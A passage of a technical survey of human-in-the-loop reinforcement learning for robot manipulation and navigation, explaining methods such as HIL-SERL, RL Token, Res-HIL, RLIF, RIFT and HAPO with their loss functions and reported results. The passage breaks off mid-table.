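The last step keeps human data from becoming a negligible share of the training data as the robot's attempts accumulate, much like the 50% target share in Sirius. But here the share determines what the critic learns from. The actor's loss consists only of the critic's estimate and a bonus for randomness in the actor's actions, with no imitation term.

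Operators step in when the robot is heading for a situation it can't recover from, or when it keeps repeating something that doesn't work. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the critic overestimate values early in training. They don't rule out long interventions altogether, since they describe their own early ones as long and sparse. Later interventions were short, and the share of steps under human control fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks they plotted.

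The policies succeeded in every evaluation trial on every task. The table lists five of the tasks and the amount of recorded motion for each, calculated from the number of stored transitions.

| Task | Training time | Recorded motion | Success | Time per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 42 min | 100% | 3.8 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 17 min | 100% | not reported |
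| Car dashboard assembly, two arms | 2 h | 60 min | 100% | 8.8 s |
| Handing over an object, two arms | 2.5 h | 72 min | 100% | 13.6 s |
| Timing belt assembly, two arms | 6 h | 180 min | 100% | 7.2 s |

The training time of 1 to 2.5 hours in the paper's summary excludes the timing belt task. Each result comes from 100 trials, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Attempts took an average of 5.4 seconds across tasks, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies that imitated human data.

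The conditions were also narrow. The starting position varied by 2 centimetres for the dashboard and the timing belt, and not at all for the handover. Luo, Xu and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured environments, and they are unsure whether the method extends to much longer tasks. Under these conditions, the policies coped with some disturbances. For example, when someone forced the gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot grasped the part again and continued.

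To measure how much the human data mattered, the researchers removed parts of it:

| Human data | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 30 demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every task needed some human data, because if the robot never succeeds by chance, the critic has no reward to learn from. Corrections mattered most for the two tasks that involve aligning parts in contact. The flipping task did not need them, and the Jenga policy trained without them because a person cannot usefully correct the whip's motion during a swing.

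### RL Token: editing a VLA's proposals

HIL-SERL makes no use of what a pretrained robot model could contribute. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that newer systems of this kind still use reinforcement learning for the whole task. A robot that already picks up a screwdriver reliably would have to relearn that skill in order to learn the hard part, getting the tip into the screw.

Training a VLA with billions of parameters after every attempt is too slow, so *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the VLA, π0.6, frozen and trains two small networks alongside it. The paper is from Physical Intelligence, the company behind RECAP. The method has two stages.

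In the first stage, operators record 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the task, and the VLA trains on them. The VLA's last layer outputs a long list of vectors, which contain far too many numbers for a small network to learn from in an hour. An added encoder therefore compresses them into one vector, the RL token, and a decoder reconstructs the original vectors from it. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so the token has to retain most of what the VLA has extracted from the images. After this stage, the VLA and the encoder stay fixed.

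In the second stage, the actor receives the RL token, the robot's joint or gripper positions and the chunk the VLA proposes. It returns a chunk of its own, 10 steps long, or a fifth of a second. For a robot with 14 joint and gripper values, that is 140 numbers. The actor minimises

L = −Q(x, a) + β ‖a − ã‖²

where x is the RL token with the robot's positions, a is the actor's chunk, ã is the VLA's proposal and β is the price of departing from it. Suppose that moving the gripper to the left raises the critic's estimate by 0.2 per millimetre and β is 0.1. An edit of d millimetres changes the loss by −0.2d + 0.1d², which is lowest at 1 millimetre. With β at 0.2, the best edit is half a millimetre. If the critic's estimate does not change with the action, the best edit is zero and the robot does what the VLA proposed.

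This penalty has the same purpose as the price on divergence in advantage-weighted regression.

Early in training, when the critic is still uninformative, the actor could learn to simply copy the proposal. To prevent this, the computer replaces the proposal with zeros in half of the training samples, so the actor has to produce an action from the RL token alone.

When a person takes over, the method stores their action chunk as both the executed action and the reference ã. The penalty then pulls the actor towards the correction, so it works like an imitation loss on those chunks.

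Chunks also make the critic easier to train. The difficult phases last 5 to 20 seconds, which is 250 to 1,000 steps at 50 steps per second. Without chunks, training has to propagate a reward at the end back through every step. Chunks of 10 steps reduce this to 25 to 100 decisions.

#### Results on four precision tasks

The four tasks were driving a 3-millimetre screw with an electric screwdriver, threading a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. The VLA handled the easy parts of each task. During training, a person decided when to switch from the VLA to the actor and marked each attempt as a success or failure. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts and 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot motion, depending on the task.

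On the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already fairly reliable with the Ethernet cable and the charger, but the insertion phase became about three times as fast. When the robot performed the screw and zip-tie tasks from the beginning, errors in the earlier stages lowered overall success, but Xu, Springenberg and colleagues still report gains of 40% and 60%.

In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the median Ethernet cable insertion took 228 steps (4.6 seconds) for the VLA, 146 (2.9 seconds) for human operators and 66 (1.3 seconds) for the trained policy. The paper reports that the mean fell by only a factor of two. Half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than any demonstration. The VLA tended to approach the port, back off and try again. The trained policy pressed the connector in and wiggled it if it caught, which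 no operator had demonstrated.

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method on the Ethernet task. Removing the penalty hurt performance the most. Replacing the RL token with a standard image network halved the number of successful insertions per unit of time. Hiding the VLA's proposal from the actor did not lower its final performance, but the robot failed more often during training, which is a drawback on a physical robot.

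HIL-SERL did not learn the Ethernet task at all in their tests. They attribute this partly to the set-up. The original experiments sent the robot 10 commands per second and kept its movements inside a box, whereas theirs sent 50 and had no box. The result is therefore stronger evidence that HIL-SERL is sensitive to these choices than evidence of which algorithm is better.

### Res-HIL: adding a correction to a frozen policy

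A robot does not need a large VLA to benefit from a pretrained policy. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, start from a small policy cloned from 20 demonstrations, freeze it and train a second network whose output they add to it:

executed action = base action + residual

The last layer of the residual network starts with all its weights at zero, so at the beginning of training the robot behaves exactly like the cloned policy.

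Each takeover changes the training in two ways. First, it shows what the residual should have been. If the base policy would have moved the gripper 4 millimetres to the left and the person moved it 1 millimetre to the right, the right residual is 5 millimetres to the right. The actor's loss is

L = −Q(o, a_base + a_res) + 0.005 ‖a_res‖² + 0.4 ‖a_res − (a_human − a_base)‖²

where the last term applies only to demonstrations and corrections. The middle term keeps the residual small.

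Second, the takeover lowers the rewards for the robot's last three actions before it. The penalty is 0.05 for the action closest to the takeover, then 0.03 and 0.018 for the two before that. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt are penalized. Success earns 10 points, so the penalties total at most about 2% of that.

Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the method on inserting a peg, fitting a lid into a vent opening, and routing a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 for the others. They repeated each training run three times and tested every policy from 50 starting positions.

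| Success rate | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Vent lid | Cable, 2 cameras | Cable, 3 cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned from 20 demonstrations | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Cloned from 100 demonstrations | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| HIL-SERL, 10 minutes | 90% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| HIL-SERL, final | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL, 10 minutes | 100% | 64% | 50% | 66% | 92% |
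| Res-HIL, final | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes. If recording 20 took a fifth as long, Res-HIL needed between 26 and 57 minutes of a person's attention in total, about as much as recording 100 demonstrations on most tasks. Res-HIL used that time better because the corrections concentrated on the base policy's mistakes.

Res-HIL's advantage over HIL-SERL is clearest on the cable tasks, which take longest. On the peg tasks, the two methods' final results were about the same, but HIL-SERL's successful attempts were faster. In the vent task, they took 2.0 seconds, compared with 6.0 for Res-HIL. Staying close to a slow base policy seems to make Res-HIL somewhat slower.

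HIL-SERL had an 84% success rate on the vent task. The lid has to go in one edge first, but the policy sometimes pushed it straight through the opening. Counting those attempts as successes would raise the rate to 100%. Iavorskaia and colleagues counted them as failures because they could damage the parts.

ResFiT, which trains a residual without any takeovers, started from 100 demonstrations and ended at 4% success on the easy peg task, while a policy that only copied 100 demonstrations reached 84%. In the paper that introduced it, *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, ResFiT raised success on real robots from between 14% and 23% to 64%, with 15 to 76 minutes of data. The low score on the peg task may therefore reflect the short training time or the particular robot. But it still shows that practice can make a working policy worse while the critic is poor.

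On the easy peg task, Iavorskaia and colleagues also removed one component of the method at a time. The full method converged in 8 minutes, compared with 16 minutes without the zero start. Without the takeover penalty, success was 92% after 30 minutes and the robot still needed help. Without the imitation term, success reached only 20%.

### ReF-HIL: dropping the imitation penalty near human actions

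An imitation term speeds up early learning, but it keeps pulling the actor towards the human action after the critic has found a better one. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) add two components to the usual actor and critic to try to keep the faster early learning without this later pull.

The first is a separate value estimate. An offline learner trains on the demonstrations, on takeovers that the person carried through to success, and on some failed attempts. It produces a reference policy, whose action is a_ref, and an estimate of that action's value. The online critic incurs a penalty if its own value for a_ref is lower than this estimate. If the estimate is 0.6, a critic value of 0.4 incurs a penalty and a value of 0.8 does not. The robot's experience can therefore still raise the critic's value above the estimate.

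The second component, the Human Action Fence, is a region around the actions people took. A network learns a score H(s, a) that is high for actions close to human ones in similar situations. An action is inside the fence if

H(s, a) ≥ 0.9 H(s, a_ref)

Inside, the actor follows the critic with no imitation penalty at all. Outside, a formula replaces the critic's estimate:

Q(s, a) = B(s) − c − ‖a − a_ref‖²

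B(s) is the critic's value for the reference action, and c is the cost of one step. Every action outside the fence therefore scores lower than the reference action, and the score rises as the action moves back towards the reference action. As a result, the actor cannot learn to choose actions outside the fence that the critic has overrated for lack of data.

The size of the region depends on how consistent people were. The score uses a bell curve of width σ centred on each human action. If every person had acted exactly like the reference policy, the region would extend 0.46σ in each direction. Where human actions varied around the reference, the combined curve is flatter and the region is wider.

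On five single-arm tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. The final policies succeeded in 100% of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at unscrewing a cap, 95% at fitting a gear and at routing a two-branched cable, and 91.7% at picking up and inserting a plug. HIL-SERL, with the same 20 demonstrations, stayed between 0% and 16.7% success.

That comparison needs some caution. HIL-SERL reached 94% to 100% success on the peg tasks of Iavorskaia and colleagues within 45 minutes of training, and 100% on every task in its original paper, mostly with longer training. The ReF-HIL figures come from 60 trials of each final policy, and the reported spread measures variation between batches of trials, not between repeated training runs.

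The tests with components removed are more informative. On the cable task, success fell from 95% to 46.7% without the value estimate and to 76.7% without the fence. Luo, Wang and colleagues also compared critics trained with and without the value estimate on one recorded cable attempt. After about five minutes of training, the critic's predictions differed from the actual return by an average of 0.136 with the value estimate and 0.648 without it. Without the estimate, the predictions were reasonable for the last steps, but training had not yet connected the early steps to the reward.

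On the gear task, removing the restriction on exploration raised success to 100% and cut the time per attempt by about half. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that a task requiring only small adjustments gains little from restricted exploration, and that inconsistent corrections make the restriction worse.

They also put an imitation penalty back inside the fence for the cable task. After about 70 minutes, that version succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 90% without the penalty. Res-HIL, by contrast, barely learned without its imitation term. Even without this penalty, ReF-HIL learns with human guidance, because it pulls the actor back whenever the actor leaves the fence. The two results are consistent if the pull helps while the actor is far from competent behaviour and harms learning once it is close. The evidence for this is thin, since the ReF-HIL comparison used one training run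 per version and the Res-HIL comparison used a single easy task.

### What people do during training

People do much more in these systems than correct the robot. Most basically, they help it explore. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, a robot moving at random may never receive one. Demonstrations put successes into the buffer from the start, and corrections add successes that begin where the robot got stuck.

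**Reward labels.** Somebody also has to define success. In RL Token, a person marks every attempt. HIL-SERL's classifier replaces most of that work, but because it checks every frame, even a low error rate matters. If it wrongly reported success in 1% of frames, independently, it would reward 87% of failed attempts lasting 200 steps. Real errors tend to cluster in similar images, so the true figure would be lower, but the risk is a good reason to collect extra examples of false positives, as Luo, Xu and colleagues did. Another option is to adapt the reward during training. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that turns occasional takeovers into a continuous reward signal, and reports 28% less human effort across six tasks.

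**Resets.** Minutes of robot data are a poor measure of how long a person has to stand next to the robot, partly because the task has to be reset after each attempt. A plugged-in cable, for example, has to be pulled out again. In HIL-SERL, a scripted motion reset the memory card task, but a person reset the dashboard, handover, timing belt and Jenga tasks. Recorded motion made up only about half of the training time for the dashboard and the belt. In RL Token's Ethernet task, 15 minutes of robot data took two hours to collect, with resets and other overhead filling the rest.

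The survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* notes that frequent random movement on a real robot can be hazardous and costly. Iavorskaia and colleagues told operators to take over when a motion was likely to cause failure, damage or a situation the robot could not recover from, and to hand back control once the robot could recover. HIL-SERL also protects the hardware with a low-level controller that limits how hard the arm can push during contact, whatever the actor commands. After the robot had assembled the whole motherboard, the computer booted, so the delicate parts had survived.

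A well-timed rescue also leaves the critic without data on the failure it prevented. If the operator takes over just before the gripper hits the board, the buffer contains the approach, the rescue and perhaps a success, but no collision. Without the outcome of the robot's next action in the data, the critic can overestimate that action's value because it is close to the human's good action. This may be why long, successful takeovers inflated the values in HIL-SERL, where a takeover carries no penalty. Res-HIL's deductions supply part of the missing information. ReF-HIL lowers the value of up to 10 robot actions before each takeover relative to the reference action. It also lets the operator mark a situation as unrecoverable, which teaches the critic that no success will follow.

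## Learning from human judgements: penalties, ratings and preferences

HIL-SERL and the systems that followed it need a separate signal for success, either from a classifier or from a person who marks each attempt. For some jobs, success is hard to define. A robot that follows a pedestrian never finishes, and a car can reach its destination after driving badly. Other methods take the objective from people's takeovers, ratings or comparisons. The robot then learns to do what people accept or prefer, but it learns to do the job well only if their feedback contains enough information about the job.

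### Takeovers as penalties

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases its reward on human takeovers. The robot's last step before a takeover gets −1, and every other step gets 0, including the steps under human control. An off-policy actor-critic algorithm learns from all of these steps, which are stored in a replay buffer. Expert Intervention Learning also trains a policy to avoid takeovers, but it uses its own constraints on action costs instead of standard reinforcement learning.

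With this reward, the value of a situation is minus the discounted number of future takeovers. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, the value is −0.90 if the only remaining takeover is 10 steps away and −0.61 if it is 50 steps away. The critic therefore spreads the penalty over the steps that led to the takeover, without a fixed window like the one in Sirius.

The argument for this reward is that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies this correction learns to brake hard, whereas one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to stay out of the situation, and so can drive better than the corrections it received.

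The experiments tested this with simulated experts whose judgement could be much better than their actions. Each expert had one policy for corrections and a separate value function for deciding when to take over. The expert took over about 95% of the time when the value function rated its action clearly above the robot's, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The table gives success rates for a robot hand that turns a pen, and scores for two simulated walking figures, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

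| Task and level of the correcting expert | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Two-legged walker, 110% | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| Two-legged walker, 20% | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper, 110% | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| One-legged hopper, 15% | 108 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF's scores on the walker and the hopper hardly depended on the quality of the corrections, while the two imitation methods, DAgger and HG-DAgger, got much worse with weak experts. But the comparison is biased towards RLIF, because its takeovers were timed using a value function based on a strong policy. In the DAgger and HG-DAgger runs, the expert took over when the robot's action differed too much from the expert's own, so those methods did not benefit from the strong policy's judgement.

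The researchers also varied the quality of the judgement. With the weakest walker expert, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 34 when the value function came from a policy at the 10% level. With takeovers at random moments it was 19. The timing of the takeovers therefore carried most of the information about the task. (In the hopper task, random takeovers still gave a score of 75 with the weakest expert. One possible reason is that the buffer started with expert demonstrations whose steps all had a reward of zero, so behaviour close to the demonstrations had a higher estimated value.)

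With a real person and a real robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth by hooking it and pulling it open, and succeeded in 95% of trials after seven rounds. Both tasks started from five imperfect demonstrations, and each attempt lasted at most 5 seconds.

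### When nobody interrupts a bad policy

RLIF relies on the assumption that a policy nobody interrupts is a good policy. Luo, Dong and colleagues state it precisely in their theoretical analysis. In every situation, the expert is more likely than not to take over if the robot's action is worse than the expert's standard by more than a margin δ, and less likely than not otherwise. Call the policy that sets this standard the judge and the policy that performs the corrections the corrector. Neither of them would cause avoidable takeovers itself. The learned policy's shortfall, meaning how far its expected return is below the best possible return, then obeys

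shortfall(RLIF) ≤ min( shortfall(judge), shortfall(corrector) ) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the larger of the rates at which the learned policy's action differs from the judge's and from the corrector's. DAgger's bound has only the corrector's shortfall in place of the minimum, so clumsy corrections make it worse.

The margin δ measures how lenient the expert is. Suppose each step can earn up to 1 point, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.2, so the highest possible return is 100. With δ = 0.1, the last term is 2 points, so the bound guarantees a nearly perfect policy if the judge is perfect. With δ = 5, the last term is 100 points, which equals the highest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing.

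Real supervisors can be strict about one kind of mistake and indifferent to others. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated such a supervisor in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. The supervisor pressed an emergency stop only when the craft was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid every stop by keeping the craft away from the ground, so it never landed.

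This wasn't a failure of the learning algorithm, since a craft that stays in the air gets the highest possible reward under RLIF's objective. Pronovost and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. For each policy, let d(s, a) be the share of its time that it spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting less because of the discount. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes there. The policy's intervention rate is

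I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The possible values of d form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. The intervention rate is linear in d, so its minimum lies on a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger side.

Suppose the lander had only three basic policies: landing gently, hovering and plunging. Their mixtures form a triangle with these three policies at its corners. Plunging always triggers an intervention, and the other two never do. The policies with the fewest interventions are therefore those on the edge between landing and hovering, where success rates range from 100% for landing to 0% for hovering. Avoiding interventions rules out plunging but gives no reason to prefer landing to hovering.

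The size of this set depends on the supervisor. The set contains a single policy if the supervisor interrupts every action that differs from the best one, but if the supervisor prevents only one particular bad action, it contains almost every policy that avoids that action. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true return between two policies in the set. If that difference is small, any policy that avoids interventions is good enough.

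RLIF's actor-critic algorithm adds a bonus for randomness in the actions. Once the interventions stop, this bonus is all that is left to maximise, so among policies that avoid intervention, RLIF favours those that act more randomly. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the bonus becomes small compared with the penalty, the result is the same as training without any reward on a version of the task that permits only intervention-free behaviour.

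### RIFT: keeping close to the previous policy

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the policy that existed before the interventions to choose among the acceptable ones. This policy, π₀, usually comes from behaviour cloning. Although it makes mistakes, it contains information about what the robot is supposed to do. RIFT maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) ) ) ]

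The first term is the penalty for interventions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous policy, weighted by ω. For a single decision, the new probability of an action is proportional to π₀(a) exp(−φ(a)/ω), which is the same form as in advantage-weighted regression.

Suppose near the ground, the cloned lander plunges 89% of the time, brakes and lands 10% of the time, and flies away 1% of the time. Only plunging triggers a stop. When the penalty for deviating from the cloned policy has a weight of 0.2, RIFT plunges 5% of the time, lands 86% and flies away 9%. As that weight approaches zero, plunging disappears and the other two keep their ratio of ten to one, so the lander lands 91% of the time. A method that prefers random actions, like RLIF, would choose landing and flying away equally often.

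Pronovost and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest J has a lower intervention rate than π₀, unless π₀ already had the lowest possible rate. The best policy scores at least as well on J as π₀ does. J penalizes every policy except π₀ for divergence, so a different policy can score as well only by causing fewer interventions. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy, and it covers the intervention rate, not success at the task. The researchers also prove that no rule for choosing among intervention-free policies is best for every possible task.

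The algorithm gives each step a reward of −1 if the supervisor pressed the stop and 0 otherwise. Although a stop ends the attempt, the critic still adds its estimate for the next situation, as if the attempt had continued. When the critic counted nothing after a stop, the policy learned to avoid stops even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed.

In the main experiments, the simulated supervisor stopped the robot when its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. The researchers then made the supervisor slower or less accurate. The table gives success rates in Lunar Lander:

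| Simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that deserve a stop | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that deserve a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops 80% of good attempts | 47% | 92% |
| Needlessly stops 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

RIFT tolerated late and missing stops better than needless ones, because a needless stop also cuts off the rest of the attempt and leaves less to learn from. It also learned behaviour found in neither the cloned policy nor the expert's. When the supervisor objected even to the expert's descent speed, RIFT learned to approach more slowly and sometimes to circle back for a second attempt.

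RIFT works only if the previous policy contains useful information. When Pronovost and colleagues trained that policy on the intervention signal alone, it succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it. RIFT also can't correct a mistake that nobody penalises. When the supervisor reacted only to horizontal motion, the remaining failures were crashes into the ground.

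No people took part in these experiments, and each training run used 2.5 million steps. A real arm that receives 10 commands per second, as in HIL-SERL, would take about 69 hours to run that many steps. The results are strong evidence that the goal of avoiding takeovers can leave the task undefined, but they don't establish how well RIFT would work with a few hundred real corrections.

### Ratings and learned rewards

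RIFT's objective is a reward minus a penalty for deviating from the reference policy, the same form developers commonly use to fine-tune language models with human feedback. For a language model, the reward comes from a network trained to predict people's judgements. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the strict sense, and its main ideas come from earlier work on simulated robots and games.

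Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, an early system, in 2008. A person watches the learner act and gives positive or negative ratings. A model learns to predict the rating for each action in each situation, and the learner picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Because people react late, TAMER divides the credit for a rating among several recent actions. It doesn't add up future rewards, on the assumption that a person who rates an action has already considered its consequences. This makes learning fast, but the person has to watch constantly and rate consistently.

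Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, asked for comparisons instead. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A network r assigns a reward to every step, and R is the sum of these rewards over a clip. The model of the person's choice is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

If the network gives the clips totals of R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, it predicts a 73% probability that the person will prefer the first. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. If they pick the second, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂.

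*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the method into four repeating phases: the policy produces clips, people compare some of them, the reward network learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new reward. Because some comparisons are more useful than others, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks' predictions varied most, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a movement that nobody had demonstrated or written a reward for.

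The same survey describes a later version that adds demonstrations and assumes people always prefer them to the learner's own attempts. RECAP makes a similar assumption about corrections.

The choice formula is an assumption about how people judge clips. The clips usually begin in different situations, since a robot can't return to an arbitrary earlier state. Suppose one clip begins with a nearly folded shirt and the robot does nothing useful, while the other begins with a crumpled heap and the robot makes good progress. Someone judging the result will prefer the first clip, while someone judging the robot's decisions will prefer the second. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that if people judge decisions, the network learns something close to an advantage, not a reward. Adding up its outputs over time, as reinforcement learning does with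 rewards, would then be a mistake.

A learned reward can also fail when the policy changes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* examines rewards that worked for the policy trained alongside them but could not train a new policy from scratch. Such a reward is accurate only for the behaviour people compared.

### Takeovers as good and bad labels

Comparing clips takes people's time after the robot has finished. A takeover already contains a judgement, and methods from language models can use it without a reward network. The best policy in advantage-weighted regression was proportional to μ exp(A/β). Solving that formula for the advantage gives

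A = β log( π\* / μ ) + a constant for each situation

so the logarithm of how much a policy has raised the probability of an action above the reference can serve as the action's score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this to train a language model directly on pairs of answers. Its usual form needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that a robot can't easily supply pairs of actions to compare, because it can't go back and try a second action in the same situation. Their method, HAPO, builds on KTO (2024), which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each example. HAPO labels the robot's last 10 actions before a takeover as undesirable, and labels demonstrations, corrections and the robot's other actions as desirable.

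Let r = log( π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o) ), where π_ref is the policy at the start of the round, and let z₀ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Each action contributes a utility

v = λ_D σ(r − z₀) if the action is desirable

v = λ_U σ(z₀ − r) if the action is undesirable

and training maximises the average of v. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ_D and λ_U are weights.

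At the start, r and z₀ are both zero, so σ is 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of a correction, so that r = 0.69, and z₀ rises to 0.1. The correction's σ rises to 0.64. If training also halves the probability of an undesirable action, that action's σ rises to 0.69. HAPO therefore pushes the policy away from the actions before a takeover, whereas Sirius only ignores them by giving them zero weight. The flat ends of the σ curve limit this push. Once an undesirable action has 1% of its original probability, its σ is 0.99, and lowering the probability further gains almost nothing.

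The weights correct a problem with action tokens. If the right interval for a joint is number 50, a policy that picks number 51 moves almost correctly and one that picks number 200 does not, but the token probabilities don't reflect this difference. HAPO therefore compares the predicted motion with the recorded one. If lᵢ is the absolute error for action i, the weights are

wᵢ = lᵢ / (sum of all errors in the batch)

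λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D wᵢ) and λ_U = exp(−β_U wᵢ)

A correction counts more if the policy is still far from it, and an undesirable action counts more if the policy would still repeat it. With both β at 10, an action that accounts for 25% of the batch's error gets a weight of 0.92 if it is desirable and 0.08 if it is undesirable. At 2% of the error, the weights are 0.18 and 0.82.

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that generates actions as tokens. In simulation, they started from policies trained on 300 demonstrations and collected 50 attempts with takeovers per task. They then changed object positions, backgrounds or textures, collected 20 more attempts in the changed scenes, and tested whether the retrained policies could still do the original tasks. The table gives average success rates:

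| Method | Four tasks | Changed scenes | Original tasks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| Cloning on all data | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Sirius weights | 39.5% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| KTO | 43.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| HAPO | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% |

Neither imitation method improved the policy on the four tasks, and training with them in the changed scenes made it worse in the original ones. KTO and HAPO avoided this decline, and Xia and colleagues credit the reference policy. The benefit of HAPO's added weights is less certain, because almost all of its lead over KTO on the four tasks comes from making coffee, where HAPO reached 60% and KTO 48%. Sirius weighting did best at placing a square nut, with 38% against HAPO's 32%.

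On a real arm that had to place a square part over a peg, training with HAPO on 20 attempts with takeovers raised success from 65% to 85%, while cloning on the same data left it at 65%. With the peg in new positions, HAPO raised success from 25% to 55%, while cloning lowered it to 10%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gain from 65% to 85% could be chance, but HAPO was also best in all three changed conditions. HAPO also improved a second VLA, π0-FAST, on two simulated tasks. Both models generate tokens. HAPO needs the probability of an action, which flow-matching policies don't readily provide, and Xia and colleagues leave such policies to future work.

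### Pairing the person's action with the robot's

A takeover can supply a preference pair if the computer records both the person's action and the one the policy proposed in the same situation, which the person rejected. The preference doesn't require knowing what the rejected action would have led to.

PVP4Real, the method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trains a critic on these pairs without any reward. At every step under human control, the critic learns to assign +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the policy proposed. For all recorded steps it also learns the usual target, but with the reward left out:

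Q(s, a) → γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

This spreads the values to steps where nobody intervened. The actor then maximises Q and also copies the person's actions.

PVP4Real and RLIF treat the step before a takeover very differently. In PVP4Real, once the policy has learned the correction, the best action in the takeover situation has a value of about 1, so the target for the step before it is about γ, which is nearly as high. RLIF would give that step a reward of −1. PVP4Real therefore teaches the robot what to do in a difficult situation but gives it little reason to avoid one.

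The researchers trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, each from scratch in 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of human supervision. The delivery robot had to drive along a corridor using only colour and depth images. It succeeded in 100% of trials at driving straight, compared with 25% for a policy cloned from a similar amount of human driving. It also did better at passing fixed obstacles (85% against 50%), passing moving people (90% against 45%) and emergency stops (100% against 60%). The four-legged robot learned to follow a person, and it kept up in all 20 trials when the person turned sharply, a movement absent from its training. A cloned policy failed every time. Since cloning was the only comparison on the real robots, these tests don't show how much of the benefit came from the critic and how much from having corrections in the data.

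Manipulation seems to need a reward as well. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, start with ordinary reinforcement learning, with 1 point for success, and add a loss for the actor on the recorded pairs:

L = g(s) · ( ‖a − a_person‖ − ‖a − a_rejected‖ )

This loss falls as the actor's action a moves towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate g(s) is a network that sets how strongly the loss acts in each situation. On steps where people intervened, the gate's target is σ( Q(s, a_person) − Q(s, a_policy) ), with a_policy a new action from the current policy. The target is 0.5 when Q is equal for both actions and lower when Q is higher for the policy's action. If the only reward is one point for success, Q stays roughly between 0 and 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. On the robot's own steps, training pushes the gate towards zero.

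Mo and colleagues compared six methods on a real robot arm and adapted PVP, the predecessor of PVP4Real, to tasks with a success reward. SiLRI adds an imitation network trained on the interventions, and HACO learns from takeovers without a task reward.

| Success without help | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
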